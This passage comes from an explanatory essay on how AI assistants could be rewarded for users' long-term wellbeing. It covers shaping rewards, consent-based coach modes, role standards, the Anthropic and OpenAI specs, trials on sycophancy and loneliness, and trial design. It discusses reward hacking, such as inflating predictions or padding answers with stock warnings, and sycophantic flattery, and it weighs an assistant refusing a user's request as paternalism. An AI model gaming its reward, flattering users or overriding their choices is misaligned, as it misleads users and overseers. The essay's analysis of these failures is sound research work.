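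Potential-based shaping lets developers use the predictions without letting them replace the goal. At each turn, the assistant's reward is the change in the predicted outcome. At the end, the developer subtracts the last prediction and adds the real result. Suppose the prediction goes from 40 to 55, then 50, then 70, and a follow-up three months later gives 60. The assistant receives 15, −5 and 20 along the way and loses 10 at the end, for a total of 20. That total is the real result minus the starting prediction, so the assistant gains nothing by inflating the predictions midway. But if the user never answers the follow-up and the developer uses the last prediction as the result, inflating that prediction increases the total reward. Anderson and colleagues also note that shaping doesn't specify the goal. Someone still has to decide whether a higher score means less regret, more progress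 or truer beliefs.

They answer four objections, with varying success. One is that ordinary preference training is the right default, because an assistant trained to consider users' long-term wellbeing will seem intrusive and lose users. They reply that the default can stay. This spares people who only want a spreadsheet fixed from intrusion, but anyone who asks the default assistant about a divorce will also get an assistant shaped by ordinary preference training.

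Others object that following users for months is noisy and invades their privacy. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is hard, and ask for voluntary follow-ups that collect as little data as possible. They add that engagement, the usual alternative, also affects people's lives in the long run, and nobody audits it. That is a good argument against engagement, but it doesn't show that the follow-ups would be accurate enough to train on. The people who volunteer may also differ from those who don't.

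One practical objection is that developers could change the product instead of the training, for instance by adding a "challenge me" button to the existing model. But training for approval would still counteract the button, and later updates may weaken its effect. This prediction is plausible and fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, but it is still only a prediction. A developer could test it fairly easily by giving the same coaching instructions to a model trained for coaching and one that was not, then comparing how often each gives in when users disagree.

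The remaining objection is that the mode imposes contested values and invites paternalism. Anderson and colleagues rely on consent to answer it.

### What consent to a mode settles

Suppose the café user enabled the coach in March. In June she asks for the resignation letter, and the coach asks how many months of rent she has saved. She says she doesn't want to discuss it, and the coach writes the letter. She had asked to be challenged and still made the final decision, so this doesn't seem to wrong anyone.

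However, her consent to being challenged does not extend to being refused. Answer C would be justified only if she had said something much more specific, such as "don't write me a resignation letter until I've shown you a budget". Then C would follow one of her preferences at the expense of another, and the developer would have to decide whether June's request cancels March's instruction. If it always does, as the proposal's right to override implies, the mode will do little for people who want protection from their own impulses. If it never does, the assistant may hold her to a plan she has outgrown. A delay that she sets in advance, such as one night, seems a reasonable compromise for a decision that can wait.

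Consent to a mode also doesn't determine what counts as wellbeing within it. A user who switches on "long-term wellbeing" hasn't said whether she would rather be spared regret or told the truth. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode optimizes for. She could accept or reject a specific disclosure, such as "We reward answers that people don't regret after three months," but not a vague one like "We care about your flourishing."

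They also concede that defaults, labels and interface design can steer people into a mode, and ask for audits of these choices. An auditor could label the same mode "coach" for some users and "critic" for others. If 60% accept it under one label and 20% under the other, the label accounts for much of the apparent consent. The reward also has to be neutral about whether people keep a mode on. If the coach scores better when they do, training will favour a coach that is pleasant to keep on.

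Pushback isn't paternalistic if the user agreed to that kind of pushback and can still withdraw her consent. For users who haven't agreed, the developer still needs an account of wellbeing, or at least a set of limits, for the default assistant.

### Rewarding a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to search for the right preferences to maximize. They argue that people build preferences out of values and reasons, and revise them over time. Some options are so different that a person neither prefers one nor considers them equal. Giving her more information helps when she has a fact wrong, but not when she has changed as a person, because her old preferences may be as well informed as her new ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should meet the standards of its role, and that a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant.

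Their best evidence is that developers already ask raters how well an answer follows the instructions, or whether it is truthful and harmless. A rater who answers such a question is like a driving examiner, who reports whether the candidate drove well, not whether the examiner enjoyed the ride. On this reading, ordinary preference training has always taught assistants a standard, and its practitioners have misdescribed what they were doing. This would also remove one worry about hired raters, because strangers can judge whether an assistant did its job without knowing what the café user wants.

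Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that doesn't assume it knows what a person wants or that her wishes in one setting carry over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. It respects the values behind her requests, which may sometimes take priority over the requests, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people and may refuse to help her harm them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave society to negotiate the full standard for such an assistant.

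In the café case, a judge could apply four criteria:

| Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task she asked for | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives her what she needs for an informed decision | No | Yes | Partly |
| Doesn't claim to know which life is better for her | No | Yes | Partly |
| Leaves the decision to her | Yes | Yes | No |

B again scores highest under the role standard, this time without anyone having to predict whether she will be glad she heard about the risks. A fourth answer might write the letter, name the risks and add that she should keep her job. A reward for informed preference might favour that answer if most informed users would end up keeping their jobs. It scores lower than B under the role standard because it claims to know how she should weigh security against independence. The assistant can still tell her that six in ten cafés like hers close, if that is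 true, because staying neutral about which life she should choose doesn't require withholding facts.

Luck also has little effect on the score under a role standard. If the assistant gave her good information and the café failed anyway, the answer was still good, just as a solicitor may advise well and lose the case. The drawback is that assistants could meet every criterion while their users did badly, and the scores would not show it. A developer who adopts the standard therefore has to measure outcomes separately.

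The proposal still relies on the other accounts and on reward models. A judge who asks whether an answer gave the café user what she needed has to decide which of many risks to look for, and the sensible choice is the ones she would want to know about. This still uses informed preference, but only to choose the risks. The proposal changes what the reward should measure more than how it can go wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training assistants on human judgements about ideal assistance, and a strong optimizer could exploit those judges too, for example by adding two stock risk warnings to every answer.

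### Richer descriptions of what people value

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the field relies on preferences. Of the 94 papers it surveyed about aligning AI with human values, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in, and 87% used some form of utility maximization. The sample favors preference-based work because every paper had to cite at least one of four well-known works, including the studies by Ouyang and Bai that made preference training popular. The papers date from 2016 to 2024, so the survey also misses most of the recent work with written principles. The people classifying the papers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the overall pattern is probably right.

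In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose replacing bare preferences with "thick models of value", which record why a person wants something and how it connects to her other values. A woman who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in preference data whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. Like the critics of laundering, they argue that correcting such data already requires a view of what people value. They add that collecting the data requires knowing which questions to ask, since the possible comparisons are endless. To learn whether a person values integrity, for example, someone has to know that questions about keeping promises under pressure would reveal it.

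They are nearly as critical of plain written principles, because vague phrases encourage slogans and have to be revised constantly as new cases arise. They want a representation with enough structure to distinguish a value from a passing taste or an addiction. In one of their examples, an assistant asks about a user's health goals and learns that by health she means vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

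With this approach, B would replace its question in the café example, "How much have you saved?", which assumes that money is what matters, with "What would running it give you that your job doesn't?" The user's answer might reveal that she wants to choose her own hours, which a weekend market stall could offer for much less money. A reward model given only her comparison of two answers would never learn this. But Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples, so for now a developer can use it to write better questions and rubrics but shouldn't expect a finished replacement for reward models.

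### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mixes the accounts. In the passage on wellbeing, Anthropic tells Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests. List theorists like the word "flourishing", though a defender of informed preferences could accept the sentence too. The passage on reliance is closer to informed preference, since it allows the kinds of dependence that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming and may be happy to rely on Claude for it, while someone who has said she wants to improve may not endorse that reliance.

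Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship does them good and not out of compulsion. By this standard, return visits are not a measure of benefit. The standard resembles a role standard, with a friend in place of an assistant. Autonomy is a limit, because the user has a right to make decisions about matters in her own life, whether or not Claude expects them to turn out well. Together, these passages favour Answer B and rule out C.

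OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised on 29 October 2026, starts from five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that bears most directly on wellbeing. In it, OpenAI criticizes both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant facts or more time to think, and may raise these with her. One example is an angry email she might regret. But the model must not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has made.

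In this approach, informed preference guides what the model mentions, and stated preference determines what it then does. This avoids the problem with Answer C, where the model acts on a prediction that the user would want a budget. It also gives the same result as Yudkowsky's rule for friends, without anyone having to estimate how readily she would agree.

The value of agency is closer to an objective good. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which resembles Nussbaum's capabilities. Relationships are also treated as something closer to an objective good. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes an earlier revision that explicitly said the model should support and respect users' real-world relationships. The company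 also added emotional reliance on AI to its standard safety tests. The revision's wording makes no exception for a lonely user who prefers the chatbot to her friends and would still prefer it if informed.

Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. A reward designer can turn rules into limits more easily, while a description of good character leaves more to whoever judges the answers. OpenAI is also wary of giving its models large goals. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's aim, not one for the model to pursue by itself. OpenAI wants the model to follow a chain of command, partly out of respect for human autonomy. The same reasoning would count against an assistant that pursued each user's wellbeing as a goal of its own.

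The companies have published much less about how they turn these texts into rewards. Anthropic says that its constitution plays a crucial role in training and is the final authority on its vision for Claude, but that Claude's behaviour may not always match it and that it doesn't cover some specialized models. When Anthropic announced the new constitution, it explained that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. Reward models learn from such rankings, so the constitution's mixture of accounts can influence the scores through Claude's reading of it.

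OpenAI admits to a larger gap at present. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's statement that deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models internalize the principles.

Both documents are prose, and neither gives numerical weights for trading one value against another. The examples and judges used in training determine those trade-offs. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Model Spec's new examples, several considerations already support the answer, so the examples don't teach what to do in hard cases. With the café scores, a model can learn every comparison in which one answer is better on all accounts and still have no guidance on choosing between A and C. Developers who train from a written standard therefore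 need examples in which the accounts disagree, with the preferred answer and the reason for it published so that outsiders can object.

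## How to test whether the reward served users

Suppose the café user resigned and opened her café. A year later she is tired most days and rarely sees her friends, but she is satisfied with her life, doesn't regret resigning and has learned to keep accounts. Whether the developer concludes that the assistant's advice served her depends on which of these facts it measures.

### What each measure assumes

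Every outcome measure favours some account of wellbeing. As the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) explains, reports of momentary mood correspond to hedonism. Life satisfaction corresponds to a desire theory that counts only what people want for their lives as a whole. The two measures usually agree, but a high income raises life satisfaction more than it raises mood. An assistant that helped people into better-paid jobs would therefore score better if its developer measured life satisfaction rather than mood.

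Regret is closer to informed preference, because people judge a decision after seeing how it turned out. Anderson and colleagues suggest two established questionnaires, the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler. The Profiler covers positive emotion, absorption in activities, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, so it is close to an objective-list account. Loneliness scales and skill tests each cover a single good.

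| Measure | Account it suits best | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mood reports | Hedonism | A false belief or an abandoned goal that doesn't upset her |
| Life satisfaction | Actual preferences about her life as a whole | Losses she has stopped noticing because she expects little |
| Regret about a decision | Informed preference | Mistakes she never discovers, and options she never tried |
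| PERMA Profiler | Objective goods, as she reports them | Goods outside its five headings, such as true beliefs |
| Loneliness scale | Friendship as an objective good | The widower who feels less lonely because he thinks a chatbot is a woman |
| Skill test without the assistant | Knowledge and achievement | Whether she wanted the skill |

A developer who averages these measures has to choose weights, just as she would in a reward. It is better to report them separately.

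### Trials of advice and friendliness

People often take an assistant's advice without being better off for it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest to discuss their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of the first group said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group. More than 60% followed it even when the stakes were high.

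Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At follow-up the difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Giving the model personal details about the user raised wellbeing at follow-up by 0.05 compared with advice without them, but not above the hobby group's level. Everyone in the trial had a conversation with an assistant, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

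Longer trials have tested styles that users like. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less like a friend. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

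In the first session, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. A developer who collected ratings only on the first day would have overestimated the lasting appeal of friendliness almost threefold. People rated both kinds about equally helpful throughout. The friendlier versions left users about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and they didn't improve emotional health (a difference of 0.00 SD, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04 SD, from −0.02 to 0.10).

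An assistant's style can also do harm that a mood survey would miss. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,364 Americans who either had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks or used no assistant. GPT-4o was instructed to be sycophantic with some users, neutral with others and challenging with the rest. Users found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it, but they were less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD). The two groups did not differ in time spent with other people or in emotional wellbeing over the three weeks.

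Ibrahim and colleagues listed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so another trial should check the result. They also chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The finding is still worrying for anyone who trains on ratings, because in a separate study 55% of 500 people who tried all three versions wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

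The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting an unfamiliar fellow student or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot eased negative mood more than the journal did, but it was no better at easing loneliness. Texting a student reduced loneliness by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. A hedonist who looked only at mood could reasonably call the chatbot a success, but someone who counts friendship as a good would prefer texting a fellow student.

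### Trials of using an assistant at all

Good answers can have downsides that no rating of those answers captures. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 American ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most of them mainly used ChatGPT for productivity. The 14-day group became 0.10 SD less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. The 14-day group's mood and general wellbeing did not change detectably.

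Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from an assistant. If a user asks for a recipe, a perfect answer may replace a phone call to her mother. She has no reason to rate the answer lower, and a hindsight rating wouldn't reveal the lost call either.

The true effect may differ in size from this estimate. Zhao and colleagues had planned for effects of at least 0.3 SD, and small trials often overestimate the smaller effects they detect. The study also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who relied on it most.

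Two other trials found no significant effects from the chatbot use they assigned. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and MIT researchers assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested a companion chatbot's effect on social health and relationships in 183 people over 21 days. With about 90 people in each of two groups, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.4 SD or larger. The trial could therefore have missed an effect several times as large as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

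Few studies have tested for regret. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships on five consecutive days. Giving the model information about the user did not significantly change how much people regretted sharing information or their decisions during the study, or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it. Five days is too short to show whether people come to regret a major decision such as a divorce.

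### The missing experiment

These trials compared styles, topics, personal information or access to an assistant, but none compared assistants trained on different rewards. They show that a quality users rate highly can fail to improve their lives, and other evidence shows that training on ratings can produce such qualities. But an assistant trained on a different reward might differ in ways that nobody has thought to vary, so a developer needs to test the rewards directly.

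A researcher could train three assistants from the same starting model, one on immediate ratings, one on hindsight ratings and one on a rubric of objective goods. All three should train on the same prompts and end up about equally far from the starting model. Otherwise, the trial may only show which assistant was trained harder. A fourth group of users should get the starting model itself, to show whether a reward helped users or only harmed them less than the other rewards did.

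She would then randomly assign volunteers who already ask assistants for personal advice to one version of the assistant, without telling them which. They would use it as they like for six months. Before the trial and every month during it, they would report their mood at random moments, their life satisfaction and any regret about the most important decision they had discussed. She would also record how much time they spend with friends, and test what they know and what they can do without the assistant.

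Each assistant will probably do best on the measure closest to its own reward. If users of the hindsight-trained assistant have the least regret, that shows the training worked, but regret may still be the wrong target. The most useful result would be one assistant that matches or beats the others on every measure, because a developer could then choose it without deciding which account of wellbeing is right. If users of the list-trained assistant know more but are less satisfied, a larger trial won't determine whether they are better off.

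### How many people it needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| Difference to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 175 |
| 0.2 SD | 393 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 |
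| 0.05 SD | 6,280 |

A difference of 0.1 SD would move an average user from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. That is small for one person but important for a product with hundreds of millions of users, so it is a sensible target. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.3 SD. Their groups were more than twice the size given in the table because they wanted at least a 90% chance of detecting the effect and corrected for testing many outcomes.

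Comparing three trained assistants with one another takes three tests, and a standard correction for multiple tests raises the number of people needed to detect a difference of 0.1 SD to about 2,090 per group. If 20% drop out, the developer has to recruit about 2,620 per group, or 10,500 for all four groups. Measuring everyone beforehand and adjusting for that first score roughly halves these numbers if people's scores before and after correlate at 0.7.

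The volunteers have to be people who seek personal advice. In the ChatGPT histories that Zhao and colleagues collected, only 3.2% of conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. If a reward makes a difference of 0.1 SD to one user in ten and none to the rest, the average difference is 0.01 SD, and detecting it takes 157,000 people in each group.

### What could spoil the result

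Dropout can make a benefit appear where none exists. Suppose two assistants are equally good, and in each group of 1,000 users 800 rate their lives 7 and 200 rate them 4. The average is 6.4 in both. If half the unhappy users leave one group before the final survey, its average rises to 6.67, an apparent gain of 0.22 SD, which is more than twice the effect the trial is designed to detect.

In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 14% of those who gave up AI for two weeks missed the final survey, compared with 26% of the others. The researchers found similar results after reweighting the data, but reweighting can't correct for reasons for dropping out that nobody recorded. The developer should therefore keep surveying people who stop using the assistant and pay them as much as it pays those who continue.

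Self-reports are hard to compare over time if users' standards change. The people who talked to a sycophantic model may have had the same conversations with friends as before but expected more from them. That is a real loss under a satisfaction account, though under an objective-list account the friendships may be as good as ever. To check whether standards have changed, a developer can ask users at the start and end to rate the same short descriptions of other people's friendships. If those ratings fall along with users' ratings of their own friendships, the users' standards have risen.

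**Privacy** limits what a developer can collect, since an answer about regret may reveal that a user has left her husband. The developer could store each answer with the assistant's version but without the transcript. This would still show which version caused more regret, but not which sentence did. Many users will refuse to share more than that. In the last survey by Zhao and colleagues, 326 of the 442 respondents also shared their usage records.

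Training on a measure ruins it as a test. An assistant rewarded for low regret may discourage people from making decisions, or tell them that no better option existed. Similarly, an assistant rewarded for life satisfaction could raise it by teaching users to want less. The Happier Lives Institute cites the objection that, if satisfaction is all that matters, people could perfect their lives by wanting only things that are easy to get, such as having hair.

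Anderson and colleagues would use follow-ups for evaluation first and for training only once researchers have validated them. Even then, the developer should keep at least one measure out of both training and decisions about which version to release. A developer who tries 20 versions and releases the one whose users report the least regret is optimizing for that measure, even though no model was trained on it.

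### Warning signs in ordinary product data

A developer can't run a six-month trial for every update, but she can watch for patterns that ratings alone wouldn't show. Anderson and colleagues suggest the last three patterns in this table.

| Pattern | What may have gone wrong | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and later regret both rise | Answers please users before the consequences arrive | More users are asking about risky decisions |
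| Users return more but enjoy it less | They have become attached to something that no longer helps | They need it for work |
| A user keeps asking for the same reassurance | The answers soothe her and leave the problem alone | Her situation keeps changing |
| A user becomes more certain without new evidence | The assistant is agreeing with her | She found evidence elsewhere |
| A user asks about ever smaller decisions | She is losing confidence in her own judgement | It saves her time, and she is happy to rely on it |

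Kirk and colleagues found the second pattern in 23% of participants, who became sadder about parting from the model while liking it less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a friendlier version of the model instead of a reserved one. Among people who also discussed personal matters, the researchers estimated one more for every 11.

Rising ratings among continuing users are weak evidence that an update helped. Akbulut and colleagues found that people rated the model as more competent and useful with each session, whether or not it had any information about them. The developer should therefore keep a random group of users on the previous version and compare the two groups over the same weeks.

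Suppose thumbs-ups rise from 70% to 74% under the new version, while the share of users who regret following its advice rises from 10% to 13%. Detecting that increase in regret with 80% power takes about 1,770 follow-up answers from each group, which a large company could collect in days once the outcomes are known. If the increase is real, the developer should stop the rollout and read the conversations that users agreed to share, starting with those in which users rated the advice highly but later regretted following it.
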